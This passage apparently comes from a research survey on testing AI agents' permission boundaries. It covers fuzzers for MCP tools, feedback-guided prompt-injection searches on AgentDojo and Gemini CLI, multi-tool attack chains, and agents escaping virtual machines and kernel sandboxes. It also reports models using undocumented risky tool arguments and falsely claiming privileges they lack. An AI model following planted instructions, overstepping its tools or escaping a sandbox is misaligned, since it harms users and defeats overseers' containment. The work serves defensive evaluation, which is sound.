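Only 79 of the 253 bugs (31%) clearly involve a tool reaching beyond its scope, and 64 of those are path traversal. The rest are mostly faults in how tools handle text. They can cause harm, for instance if a browser displays the unsafe output, though Ananto and colleagues rate log injection as low impact when the log contains only debugging messages. These faults don't by themselves give an agent access to anything new, so 79 is a more useful total than 253 for someone testing a permission boundary.

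Even those 79 are faults relative to each tool's documented purpose, which may differ from a user's policy. A deletion tool works correctly when it deletes the file it is given, if that file is inside the permitted folder. In the running example, that deletion would still breach the policy, and none of ToFu's 74 checks tests for such a breach.

### What each part of ToFu contributes

Ananto and colleagues removed parts of ToFu's design one at a time and reran it on the 273 servers to see which parts matter. They did not review these results by hand, so the table counts unconfirmed candidate bugs. Its last column totals the same four classes concerning reach.

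| Version of ToFu | All candidates | Candidates that concern reach |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (average of three runs) | 430 | 150 |
| Seeds filled in from the prepared bank, without a model | 396 | 138 |
| No selection by a model, so only the 11 checks that always run | 311 | 8 |
| Neither model step | 293 | 2 |
| No seeds at all | 244 | 46 |

Without a model to help with selection, ToFu loses 95% of the candidates that concern reach, and all of those for path traversal and command injection. Ananto and colleagues emphasise that it still keeps about two thirds of its candidates overall, but that total is misleading for permission boundaries because almost all the remaining candidates are reflected output or log injection, whose checks run on every call anyway.

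Without seeds, the fuzzer produced one path-traversal candidate instead of about 100, presumably because random changes to a string seldom produce a path that leads somewhere forbidden. Filling each tool's schema with values from the prepared bank recovered most of the loss, so an evaluator with a good list of hostile values can manage without model-written seeds.

These counts are better for comparing versions than for estimating how many faults exist. For example, the complete version produced about 40 candidates for server-side request forgery in each run, but the main evaluation confirmed only seven such bugs after review and merging.

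Removing the tracers reduced the candidates in one complete run from 436 to 373. Nearly all the lost candidates were in Python servers, the only ones in which tracers can run. The outcome oracle had missed them, so an evaluator who can instrument the tool's process should use both tracers and the oracle.

Running all 74 checks on every tool, instead of having the model select them, didn't slow the fuzzer but more than doubled the number of reports. On the tools flagged only when every check ran, over 90% of the reports were false. Running every check also found 13 real bugs, in five servers, that the fuzzer had missed when the model chose the checks. Five of the 13 were in one WordPress server, where the model had chosen a check that depends on tracers although the server was written in JavaScript. Telling the model which language a server uses would probably prevent that mistake. Someone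 testing three or four tools could also run every check and read the false reports, but this would be impractical for hundreds of servers.

### What ToFu can't reach

The most obvious limit is missing credentials, which kept many tools from running. Ananto and colleagues looked at the servers that other analysers had flagged but ToFu had not. About 63% of them failed to start, hung, or rejected every input at a schema, credential or format check. Longer fuzzing wouldn't help with these servers. Ananto and colleagues suggest using seeds that contain the identifiers a tool requires, such as the number of an existing record, which would close part of the gap.

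ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it can miss faults that depend on earlier calls. In the running example, if the test project has no older version to switch to, a fuzzer can try every version name without ever making the switch delete a file. The evaluator has to create the version history first or generate sequences of calls that create it.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests sequences of tool calls by prompting the agent. It identifies a chain of tools that might be dangerous in combination and has a language model write a request that should lead the agent through the chain. It then compares the tools the agent called with the intended chain. If the agent left the chain, the model revises the request, trying to preserve the part that worked. This continues until the agent completes the chain consistently or the test reaches its limit on attempts, tool calls or time.

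Some faults produce no event that ToFu can observe. A server may accept requests from any website because of a careless setting, or it may check a file and open it a moment later, giving another program time to replace it. About a fifth of the servers flagged only by methods that read source code had problems like these. A single call with an unusual argument is unlikely to expose them.

Coverage can also be misleading because many tools are thin wrappers around much larger software, such as a web browser. ToFu measures coverage only in the wrapper, so it may appear to have explored most of the code when it has hardly tested the browser.

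### ToolFuzz: from a failing argument to a user's request

ToolFuzz also fuzzes arguments, but it does so to find requests an ordinary user might make that the agent would handle badly. Milev and colleagues blame many such failures on tool documentation that leaves out information the model needs.

The ToolFuzz paper gives the example of a map-search tool that fails on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. ToolFuzz first calls the tool directly with generated arguments until some cause an error. It tracks how the tool's code processes each argument, which reveals formats that the schema omits, such as the particular word that the map tool expects at the start of every query. ToolFuzz then gives a language model the documentation, asks it to call the tool with the failing argument, and discards the argument if the model refuses. Otherwise, a model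 writes a natural request that contains the argument. ToolFuzz keeps the request only if the agent triggers an error in the tool after reading the request.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 publicly available tools and 35 that they wrote themselves. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. A language model that could read the tools' source code, and only had to write requests that would cause errors, found 42 with 20,440 requests. Fuzzing the arguments first cut the number of requests to about a sixth, but did not find more errors.

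ToolFuzz treats an error as a failure, whereas in ToFu an error usually means the tool has correctly rejected a bad input. If the map tool rejects a long query, ToolFuzz reports a problem but ToFu's outcome oracle does not. This part of ToolFuzz would also miss a breach in which a tool reads a forbidden file without raising an error.

Another part of ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers. It sends the agent several requests with the same meaning, such as different ways of asking for a grocery shop near San Jose. It reports a failure only if the tool calls differ, the tool's outputs differ, and a model judges the agent's answer to be wrong. Even so, 534 of the 1,156 reports (46%) were false. The experiments used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so a current model might judge better. ToolFuzz is useful for making tools reliable, but its results are little evidence of whether a tool stays within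 its scope.

### VIPER-MCP: from dangerous code back to the prompt

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the server's source code and looks for paths along which a tool's argument can flow into a dangerous function without an adequate check. It covers functions that run shell commands, make network requests or access files, so all three classes of fault concern what a tool call can reach. It excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands. After finding a suspicious path, it identifies which of the server's tools leads there.

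A path in the code may still be impossible to follow in practice, so VIPER-MCP tries to get a real agent to follow it. A language model writes four requests in different styles, and the agent handles them with the server running. A hook on the dangerous function records whether the intended value arrives. Another model uses that evidence to score each request from 0 to 10 on whether the agent chose the right tool (S_tool) and from 0 to 10 on how far the argument got (S_arg). The fitness of a request is:

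F = S_tool + S_arg − ρ − κ

The penalties ρ and κ grow each time the search reuses the same request or the same path through the code, which pushes it to try others. The next round rewords the request if the agent picked the wrong tool, and changes the value if the tool was right but the value didn't arrive.

Sun and colleagues ran the system on 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each with an observed effect. They also measured what the guidance adds, using 130 servers with known vulnerabilities. The full system triggered a vulnerability in 120 of them, compared with 85 without the step that links a code path to a tool, and 77 when it picked requests at random instead of by score. The full system's miss rate of 7.7% is probably too low, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the vulnerabilities in 67 of the 130 servers. If all ten misses were among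 the other 63, it missed 16% of those.

The system takes about 15 minutes per server on average, most of it waiting for models and the agent. Unlike ToFu, which calls tools directly, it shows that an agent can be led to make the harmful call. But testing through an agent also makes tools look safer than they are. Sun and colleagues found that agents often corrected a strange argument before sending it, for example by replacing it with a more plausible value. Because of this, one vulnerability took eight rounds to confirm. If testing had stopped earlier, the tool would have seemed to have a safeguard that actually came from the model.

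The choice of model for writing and scoring the requests matters even more. On the same 130 servers, using GPT-5.4-mini led to successful triggers in up to 88, while using Claude Haiku 4.5 led to no more than two because it mostly refused to write requests that probed for vulnerabilities. When a search of this kind finds nothing, an evaluator should first check whether the model wrote any usable tests.

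## Fuzzing the text that an agent reads

An instruction planted in a web page causes a breach only if it leads the model to make a forbidden call and the harness, the tool and the sandbox all allow the call. To test that whole path, an evaluator varies the text the agent reads, such as a page, an e-mail or a tool's reply. VIPER-MCP also searched through an agent, but its target was a known piece of dangerous code. Evaluators often have no such target and need another way to tell whether the search is making progress.

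### What changes when a model is in the loop

Each test is much slower because it runs a whole task, with a model call at every step. The main experiment below allowed at most 100 runs per task, while ToFu makes 100 direct tool calls in under three seconds.

A model may also ignore a text in one run and follow it in the next, so a single failed attempt doesn't show that the text is harmless. Because the input is ordinary language, these fuzzers make variants by having a language model rewrite a text rather than by changing characters at random.

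Getting useful feedback is the harder problem. Greybox fuzzers usually track whether an input runs new code. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that this reveals little about an agent, because reading a file and overwriting one can run the same code in the surrounding program. The model chooses between the two actions, and a coverage report doesn't record that choice.

Code coverage is still useful for the harness itself. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing tests of agent harnesses cover the points where the code branches on model output. The tests tried every outcome at 63 of the 165 points that handle tool actions, and at 15 of the 30 that act as policy guards. The untried outcome at a guard may be the refusal that the permission boundary depends on. An evaluator can usually test the missing outcomes with a mock model, without searching for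 persuasive texts.

Researchers have proposed other coverage measures for the agent's behaviour. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the agent called during testing, so calling three of ten tools scores 30%. It notes that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the connections between agents and tools that tests exercise, and scores allowed and restricted connections separately. In the running example, tests would have to exercise both the agent's access to the file editor and the limit on its access to the web. Neither measure captures the order of the calls. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists coverage of whole trajectories (the sequences of steps that lead to a result) as an open problem.

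### AgentDojo and searching from the outside

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how a test works. The agent operates in one of four environments: an office workspace with e-mail and a calendar, a bank, a travel agency or the messaging service Slack. The user gives it an ordinary task, such as summarising unread mail. The evaluator inserts the attacker's text at a placeholder in data the agent will read, such as the body of an e-mail. The text is meant to make the agent carry out an injection task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server.

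After the run, a short program checks the environment's state to see whether the e-mail was sent or the money was transferred. As in GrantBox, the agent already has permission to use the tools that the attack relies on, so a successful attack may breach only a boundary implied by the user's task.

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), an early fuzzer for this setting, is designed for an attacker who can't see the model, the agent's code or its tool calls, and learns only whether each attack succeeded. Because a single failure doesn't show whether a text nearly worked or was hopeless, AgentVigil tries each text on many pairs of user task and injection task. A text's score combines its success rate with a bonus for succeeding where all earlier texts had failed. When the fuzzer picks the next text to vary, it balances high-scoring texts against ones it has seldom tried.

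On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's hand-written attacks succeeded 38% of the time and AgentVigil's succeeded 71% of the time. But AgentVigil's seeds, which Wang and colleagues had gathered from published research and other sources, already succeeded 63% of the time. So 25 of the 33 percentage points of improvement came from better seeds and 8 from the search, which ran for ten rounds of three variants. ToFu's results showed the same dependence on seeds.

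The texts also transferred poorly to some other models. On GPT-4o they did no better than the hand-written attacks, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the hand-written attacks. Evaluators therefore have to run the search again for each model, since testing Claude only with texts that AgentVigil had refined on o3-mini would have made it look safer than it was.

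### VeriGrey: tool calls as feedback

An evaluator who can run the agent on their own machine doesn't have to work blind. VeriGrey records which tools the agent calls, and in what order, and uses the sequence as a substitute for code coverage. For one user task, the loop works as follows:

1. Write a starting text for each injection task, run the agent on it and record the sequence of tool calls.
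2. Pick a text from the collection and make variants of it.
3. Run the agent on each variant, again recording its calls.
4. If the agent carried out the injection task, save the text as a finding. If it didn't, but the sequence of calls is new, add the text to the collection.
5. Repeat until the runs are used up.

Texts that caused newer behaviour get more variants. Zhang and colleagues give a text one variant for calling a tool that no earlier run had called, one for a new transition (two tools called in an order not seen before) and one for a new sequence as a whole. Suppose the agent in the running example has so far only read a file, edited it and then run Git:

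| Calls in the next run | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, edit, Git | No | No | No | None; VeriGrey drops the text |
| Edit, Git | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Read, Git, edit | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Read, fetch a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The last text may have failed completely as an attack, but the fuzzer still gives it the highest priority because it made the agent try to use a tool that the user's task didn't need. If the fuzzer had recorded only whether each attack succeeded, it couldn't have distinguished this text from one that the agent ignored.

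The table leaves out the arguments, which VeriGrey also records. They matter a lot for a shell tool, because a Git command that displays history looks the same by name alone as one that removes files. But if arguments count towards novelty, a different file name makes a sequence look new, and the collection fills with near-duplicates. An evaluator copying the method would have to decide how much of an argument to compare.

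VeriGrey records tool calls by wrapping each tool function, which usually takes one added line of code per tool. A recorder placed there would probably miss calls that a permission checker refuses before they reach the tool, and those refused calls show where the agent tried to exceed its permissions.

### How much the feedback helped

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Each search covered an average of 8.7 injection tasks and stopped once the agent had carried out all of them or had been run 100 times. The figures are the average share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once.

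| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

"At least once" is a generous standard because, with about 11 runs available per injection task, a text that works one time in ten would probably count as a success. The standard suits a search for weaknesses, but 70.7% is not the chance that a single planted text succeeds.

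VeriGrey's 33-point lead is over a simple random search, and the original AgentVigil might well have narrowed it. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues built their own black-box fuzzer, inspired by it, as the baseline. Their fuzzer keeps every variant, varies each text once, and lacks AgentVigil's scoring. It also starts from a standard template instead of the collection that accounted for most of AgentVigil's gain.

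VeriGrey also differs from the baseline in how it writes its variants, so the feedback can't take credit for the whole difference. Repeating the GPT-4.1 experiment with parts switched off gives a better idea:

| Version | All injection tasks | Hard injection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6% | 21.6% |
| With feedback, but more ordinary variants | 44.0% | 13.4% |
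| Baseline, with neither | 37.7% | 11.3% |

Removing the feedback lowered the success rate by 11.1 points. With ordinary variants, the feedback seems to add only about 6 points, based on the last two rows, though those two versions may differ in other small ways. How VeriGrey writes its variants mattered more than the feedback. Feedback made the biggest difference on the hard tasks, where removing it halved the success rate. Those tasks usually take more steps, and a text that gets the agent through some of them can show up as a new sequence long before the attack succeeds.

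The comparison between models is less clear because, in each search, the same model wrote the variants and powered the agent under test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower figure could mean that it resists planted instructions better than GPT-4.1, or that it is worse at writing them. To compare agents, an evaluator would need to use the same model to write the variants for each one.

### A weak search flatters a defence

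Zhang and colleagues then added four defences to the GPT-4.1 agent and repeated the test on about a third of the user tasks. The last column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Defence | Baseline's success | VeriGrey's success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
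| Mark tool outputs as data | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop the agent if a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Tool filter | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request did almost nothing against VeriGrey, though someone testing with the baseline alone would conclude that it more than halves the risk. The classifier stopped most attacks but also a good deal of legitimate work.

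Only the tool filter resembles a permission rule. Before the agent starts, a model lists the tools that the user's task requires, and the agent can call only those. The attacker's text can't influence the list because the agent hasn't read that text yet. The filter cut VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7% to 17.4% and barely affected users when there was no attack. It prevented many forbidden actions, but the agent still completed only 48.8% of users' tasks during attacks.

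The attacks that got past the filter must have used tools on the approved list. A stricter list couldn't stop them without also breaking the user's task. Stopping them requires a rule about the tools' arguments, such as one that limits who can receive an e-mail.

### Gemini CLI's unrestricted shell

The most direct result about a permission boundary came from a real product, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a known bug and then run a security scan with an outside tool whose replies the attacker controlled. The five hard tasks among their ten injection tasks involved reading or changing things outside the agent's assigned folder.

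Each group of five tasks had a budget of 50 runs, because running this agent was expensive. VeriGrey accomplished nine of the ten tasks and the baseline six. Of the hard tasks, VeriGrey accomplished four and the baseline one.

Those successes exposed a gap in the boundary. Many of Gemini CLI's tools can't access files outside the project folder, but its command-line tool had no such restriction. A user who saw the file tools block a request might reasonably have assumed that the limit covered the whole agent. In the running example, the rule "may edit only this folder" would have restricted the editor, but the agent could still have used the shell to edit files elsewhere.

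An evaluator could have found that gap without a model, by sending the shell tool one harmless command that writes a marker outside the folder. *Ring-0 by Default* did something similar. The fuzzing adds evidence that text from an outside tool can lead the agent to exploit the gap. It doesn't show that a cautious user would approve the agent's actions, since the researchers had set Gemini CLI to allow every action without asking. They ran it in a disposable container and left its other settings unchanged.

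Adding the tool filter reduced VeriGrey's successes to five and the baseline's to three. The baseline's three included a hard task it had failed without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so that success was probably chance. Because each search ran only once, a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence of a real effect.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

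GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 are old now, and developers train newer models to resist planted instructions. Evidence from later models suggests that fixed attacks are much less effective than they were, but that searches still find some attacks that work.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install skills, which are small add-ons with written instructions. They took ten skills that security scanners had flagged. In their original form, only one of the ten led the assistant to misbehave with each of the three models tested. After VeriGrey searched for variants, with up to 20 runs per skill, ten did so with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The test had no black-box baseline, so we can't tell how much the tool-call feedback contributed. The researchers had also picked skills whose bad behaviour would be visible in the agent's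 record.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence, and a filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero. That zero overstated the filter's protection, because a search that adapted its texts to the filter still succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the banking environment. The filter also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

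*AutoDojo* also found that the user's wording affects how often attacks succeed. In the banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most for the agent to decide, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. In the running example, an instruction to do anything else stands out if the user asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake in one file. But when the user asks it to deal with whatever is in the notes file, the agent can't easily tell the user's wishes from someone else's. An evaluator who tests only precise requests will therefore underestimate the risk.

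Feedback-guided search doesn't always perform best. *IterInject* (2026), which refines its texts using feedback from earlier attempts, beat AgentVigil on three of four newer models but did slightly worse on the fourth, GLM. IterInject's success rate averaged 53.7% in banking but 11.1% in the office workspace. *IterInject* suggests that this is because the banking goals look more like things a user would ask for.

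One weakness of AgentDojo is that its injection tasks are fixed in advance, so a fuzzer can try thousands of texts without ever trying a different goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests goals that stay close to the user's task. In one example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop written from planning notes, with private contact details left out. An attacker could try to replace the announcement with something unrelated, or to produce one that is correct except that it includes the organiser's phone number.

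Gong and colleagues evaluated seven models on language tasks and on two agent benchmarks, one of them AgentDojo, with three attempts per case. Injected goals close to the user's task succeeded more often than fixed goals for every model in both settings. The gap was wide even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection. On the language tasks, its failure rate was 3.2% with fixed goals, 18.4% with harmful goals close to the task, and 36.7% when the goal was merely a wrong answer. A wrong answer doesn't breach a permission boundary, though a disclosure or an unauthorised tool call can. The researchers didn't use a search adapted to each model, so the difference came from the choice of goals.

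### Searching towards a sensitive operation

VeriGrey explores whatever the agent will do. When the source code is available, an evaluator can instead start from the most harmful operations and look for a request that reaches them. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which starts with a list of sensitive functions, such as those that run code or query a database. AgentFuzz finds each place where the agent's code calls one of these functions and traces backwards through the functions that lead there.

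The names along that path are useful in themselves. Developers tend to name a tool for what it does, so a language model can read the names and write a plausible request for that tool. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions ran, and scores it:

F = αS + βD − P

S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target path in meaning. D is x⁻ᵏ, where x is the shortest distance in the code between anything that ran and the sensitive operation. If k is 1, D is 1 at a distance of 1 and 0.25 at a distance of 4. P is a penalty that grows each time the search reuses the same request or path, and α and β set the weights.

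Distance alone would be a poor guide. Suppose the dangerous code is in a tool that searches documents after checking permissions. A request that makes the agent use the ordinary document search may be as far from that code as one that makes it search the web, but the first needs only a small change of wording to reach it. Many agents also choose their tools while running, in a way that analysis of the code can't follow. AgentFuzz then treats the distance as infinite, but the rating for meaning can still guide the search.

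This is consistent with VeriGrey's argument about code coverage. Counting newly executed code is a poor way to explore an agent's behaviour in general, but measuring distance from a particular line is useful when the goal is to reach that line.

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. They confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, and 23 are now listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Existing tools had missed 24 of the 34. The attacker in these tests is a user who sends requests to an agent running on someone else's server. If the agent runs on the user's own machine, the same flaw is serious mainly when an attacker can also trigger it by planting text that the agent reads.

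### Failures that need several tools

An agent might search the web for a patch, download it, save it as a file and run it. Each step makes sense for a user who wants a bug fixed, and a test of any one tool might find nothing wrong, but together the steps let a stranger's text run as a program. *ChainFuzzer* looks for such combinations. With 50 tools, there are more than six million possible sequences of four calls, most of them pointless, so the paper's main contribution is a way to choose which ones to test.

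*ChainFuzzer* works backwards from tools that contain a sensitive function, keeping only those where something in the tool's input can reach that function. This excludes a tool that always runs the same command. It then looks for other tools that could supply that input. Some links are direct, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool takes one. Others go through storage, when one tool writes to a file or database that another later reads. These are easy to miss because neither tool refers to the other.

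These rules produce too many links, because almost any tool that returns text can feed almost any tool that accepts it. A language model therefore discards chains that no realistic task would involve, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index from the summary. To test each remaining chain, *ChainFuzzer* tries to get a real agent to complete it by repeatedly revising the request, as described earlier, and then checks for a harmful effect.

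| Stage, across 20 open-source agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
| Tools whose input reaches a sensitive function | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a request that worked five times in a row | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 (82.74%) |

The researchers checked 200 candidate chains by hand and found that 183 were correct at every link. With the first version of the request, the agent completed the intended chain in only 27% of runs, but revising the request raised that to 95%. An evaluator who tried each chain once, without revising the request, would have concluded that most of them were impossible.

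The 82.74% figure is a good reason not to stop after testing tools one by one, but it's weaker as a measure of breaches. For command execution, *ChainFuzzer* counts a success when text an attacker can influence reaches a function that runs commands. That can include tools meant to run commands, which VIPER-MCP excluded. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 200 involve running commands or code, so this way of counting could affect more than half the total.

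In 225 cases the hostile text came from the user's own request, and in 140 it came from content that the agent read. Only those 140 are indirect prompt injection. A company that offers an agent to the public has to consider both kinds, but someone running an agent for themselves can ignore most of the 225.

*ChainFuzzer* and AgentFuzz were each tested on 20 agents. *ChainFuzzer* reports more than ten times as many vulnerabilities, but the two sets of agents and the counting rules differ. Its single-tool vulnerabilities alone number 63, compared with AgentFuzz's total of 34. AgentFuzz's count has firmer outside support because of the CVE identifiers.

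Blocked network access, a strict sandbox or a missing password can also stop a chain that worked in the laboratory. *ChainFuzzer* lists this as a limitation on reproducing its results. An evaluator of permissions is more interested in this effect, and can measure it by running the same chains with the boundary switched on and seeing which ones still work.

### Asking the agent to find its own weak points

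An easier way to find candidate chains is to prompt the agent for them. Chen and Cong (2025) reason in *AGENTGUARD* that the model inside an agent already has information about its tools, plans realistic sequences of calls and has permission to run them. AgentGuard has the model propose unsafe sequences, write a test for each that checks for the harmful outcome, and run the tests. It then generates sandbox rules to block the sequences that worked and repeats the tests with the rules in force.

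That last step is useful whatever produced the tests, because it shows whether a fix works. But the evidence for AgentGuard is limited. Chen and Cong built it during a hackathon and tried it on one coding agent, Aider, with GPT-4o. The model proposed attacks using tools it didn't have, though less often when it had to list its real tools first. It was fairly good at writing tests that ran. But most of its sandbox rules failed because they referred to file labels that nobody had created, and only a few passed the whole process. The paper gives no success rates, and a current model would very likely write better rules.

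More fundamentally, the method relies on the model to report every unsafe sequence it can identify. If it misses a danger when planning, it may miss it again when testing. *ChainFuzzer*'s search through the code doesn't depend on what the agent reports, although a model does filter the results.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) applies this kind of enumeration to safety tests themselves. Its system, SafeAudit, generates many chains of tool calls, combines them with different user scenarios, and searches for unsafe patterns that an existing set of tests does not cover. In one example, an agent transfers money to an out-of-date account number. Nobody planted an instruction to cause this, and a filter that checks only the agent's words would not flag it.

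### Overreach without an attacker

Even without an attacker, agents can exceed their permissions because they are trying to finish a task. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested one way this might happen. The server behind a tool may silently accept arguments that the schema doesn't list. For instance, the file editor in the running example might have an undocumented switch for deleting files. If the user asks the agent to free some disk space, the model might guess that the switch exists and use it to delete a file.

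The researchers wrote schemas for six tools, five of which had risky hidden arguments. The sixth, a weather tool, served as a control. They gave 16 models requests that called for the hidden abilities, worded each request in four ways, and ran each version with two sets of standing instructions, for a total of 768 tests. One set told the model to try its best even when the documented arguments seemed insufficient. The other told it to use only documented arguments and to say so if the task was impossible.

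Models used a risky hidden argument in about six calls (0.78%). All of these came from three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5. None of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models did it. The rate was lower with the stricter instructions (0.60%, down from 0.93%), but the difference is only one or two calls and could easily be chance.

Alam and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that, in about 66% of the tests, the model's written answer claimed or implied a privilege it didn't have. For example, a model would send an ordinary call to a code-running tool and announce that the code would run outside the sandbox. They call this a safety illusion, because a check of the arguments alone would pass the call.

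For a permission boundary, the first figure matters more. A false claim about escaping a sandbox can mislead the user, but it isn't a breach, because the code still runs inside the sandbox. Some of the requests were also explicitly for the forbidden ability, so a model that repeats the request while making a harmless call may look worse than it is. A keyword filter and then a small model, GPT-4o-mini, selected the answers that counted.

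The low rate of 0.78% has limits. The tools had no working server behind them, so the test recorded what the models tried to do but not what would have happened. Each combination ran only once. The models also had to guess the hidden arguments from the request alone, whereas a real agent might find them in an error message or the tool's source code.

A server can remove the risk by rejecting any argument that its schema doesn't list, and an evaluator can test this by calling the tool directly with an unlisted argument. A fuzzer that builds every call from the schema, as ToFu does, won't test this because it never sends unlisted arguments.

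## Testing the sandbox itself

Anthropic's reply to the complaint about deny rules was that anyone who needs a hard boundary should use the operating system or a sandbox. That advice is only as good as the sandbox. The isolation software may have a bug, or its configuration may leave a route open. Even if both are sound, a trusted program outside may later act on a file that the agent wrote. Each kind of fault needs its own test:

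| What is under test | Example of a fault | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation software | A bug in a virtual machine lets code inside it run on the host, the real computer underneath | System-call fuzzing; capable agents that hunt for exploitable bugs |
| Configuration | An empty list of permitted sites opens the whole internet | Checks of stated properties; one agent under several protections |
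| Trusted programs outside | An editor runs a settings file that the agent wrote | Tracing files from the agent to whatever reads them |

### Fuzzing the kernel

A program opens files, starts processes and sends data by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container limits what its programs can see, but they share the host's kernel, so one exploitable kernel bug may be enough for a program to escape. gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine. Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI argued in a July 1 talk, reported by The Stack, that microVMs are clearly the best of the three for agents.

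Google's syzkaller, a greybox fuzzer, is the best-known fuzzer for system calls. Wu (2025), in *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem*, names it and American Fuzzy Lop among the fuzzers behind the main advances in automated bug-finding. It works from written descriptions of each call's arguments, much as ToFu works from input schemas. It generates sequences of calls because some calls need the results of earlier ones, such as a call that reads a file after another has opened it. Its oracle is a kernel crash or a warning from a built-in checker for memory errors. This oracle suits isolation software but not configuration faults, which rarely cause a crash.

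Language models now find kernel bugs in large numbers too. According to a count by kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, cited in TechSpot (2026), Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities each. The figure has since risen to nearly 2,000, which TechSpot attributes to AI.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, describes one such search. Some agents looked for flaws in the Linux kernel, and later stages confirmed each flaw, judged whether an attacker could exploit it and wrote a patch. One run confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary program gain higher privileges, and it cost $1.2 million in model use. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each.

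A given sandbox may have fewer than 948 ways out. Many sandboxes block system calls that their programs don't need, which puts some of the faulty code out of reach. In a microVM, a kernel flaw may give an intruder control only of the microVM's own kernel. In August, the cloud company Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million for escapes from its Vercel Sandbox, which runs agents' code in containers inside microVMs. The offer excluded escapes that got out of the container but not the microVM.

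Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that the programme turned up a deeper flaw, which Vercel's chief executive confirmed. It was a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that many virtual machines depend on. Paulos Yibelo, the researcher who found it, said it gave him full control of the host from inside a guest machine. Before the programme opened, Vercel had also tested the sandbox with an open-weight model that had no safeguards. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the microVM's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote its own fuzzer.

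### Trail of Bits: one virtual machine, three rounds of patching

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, describes testing the kind of virtual machine he would normally use to isolate an agent. He had early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The agent's goal was to escape the virtual machine and read a file on the host, which ran Debian 12 Linux. Each time the agent succeeded, he updated the host and ran the agent again.

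| State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel some weeks out of date | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, with no public exploit | The host froze after about an hour |
| Kernel fully updated through Debian | Two flaws in a networking library, both already fixed by its developers | Escape |
| Virtual-machine software rebuilt from the latest source, with few features | Three unknown flaws and one whose fix Debian's kernel lacked | Escape |

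Dinaburg counts all three rounds as escapes, though in the first the host computer froze before the agent could read the file. He has no doubt that a revised attempt would have worked, and the later rounds make that plausible. The freeze also affected the host, which is outside the virtual machine. But an oracle that checked only for the file's contents would have recorded two escapes.

In the second round, the agent used two flaws that were already known. Debian hadn't shipped the fix for one, and the other had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Someone who had installed every available update would have thought the host was fully patched.

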